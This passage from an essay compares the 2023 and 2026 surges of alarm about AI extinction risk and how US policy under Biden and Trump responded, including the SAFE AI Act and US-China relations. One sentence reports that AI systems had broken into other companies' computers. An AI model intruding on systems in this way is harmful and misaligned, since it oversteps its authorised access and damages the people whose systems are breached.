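The two presidents differed more than the two surges did. Biden told his staff to hurry, while Trump said two days after Coxon's post that he had no concerns about AI causing extinction, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026). His officials then attacked effective altruism as the source of such fears. They seem not to have persuaded the public. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The same alarm might have led to a binding order within months if Biden had been in office in 2026, and the first surge might have produced little more than an accord if Trump had been in office in 2023.

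International policy changed for the same reason. In 2023 the United States and China both signed the Bletchley declaration. In October 2026 Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at his summit with Xi Jinping (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Alarm about extinction was, if anything, louder than in 2023, so a weaker public reaction can't explain the change.

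Other differences should have made policy easier in 2026. AI systems had broken into other companies' computers, so legislators had real incidents to consider. Governments and companies had also kept much of what they set up after the first surge. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn, for example, part of the dispute was about their contact with METR, an outside evaluator of a kind that hardly existed before 2023. Because there are only two surges to compare, and they differ in at least three large ways, nobody can say how much each difference mattered.

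The first surge may have created an agency that the second could use. The SAFE AI Act would give many of its new powers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the Commerce Department set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Altman's agency would have had to start with no staff, no tests and no working relationship with the companies. Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong law in the first few months of 2027, and thinks Trump might sign it. That forecast is bold because Trump can still veto any AI bill, as Revell notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (2026). Even the largest Democratic majorities that Hashim thought possible would need many Republican votes to override a veto.
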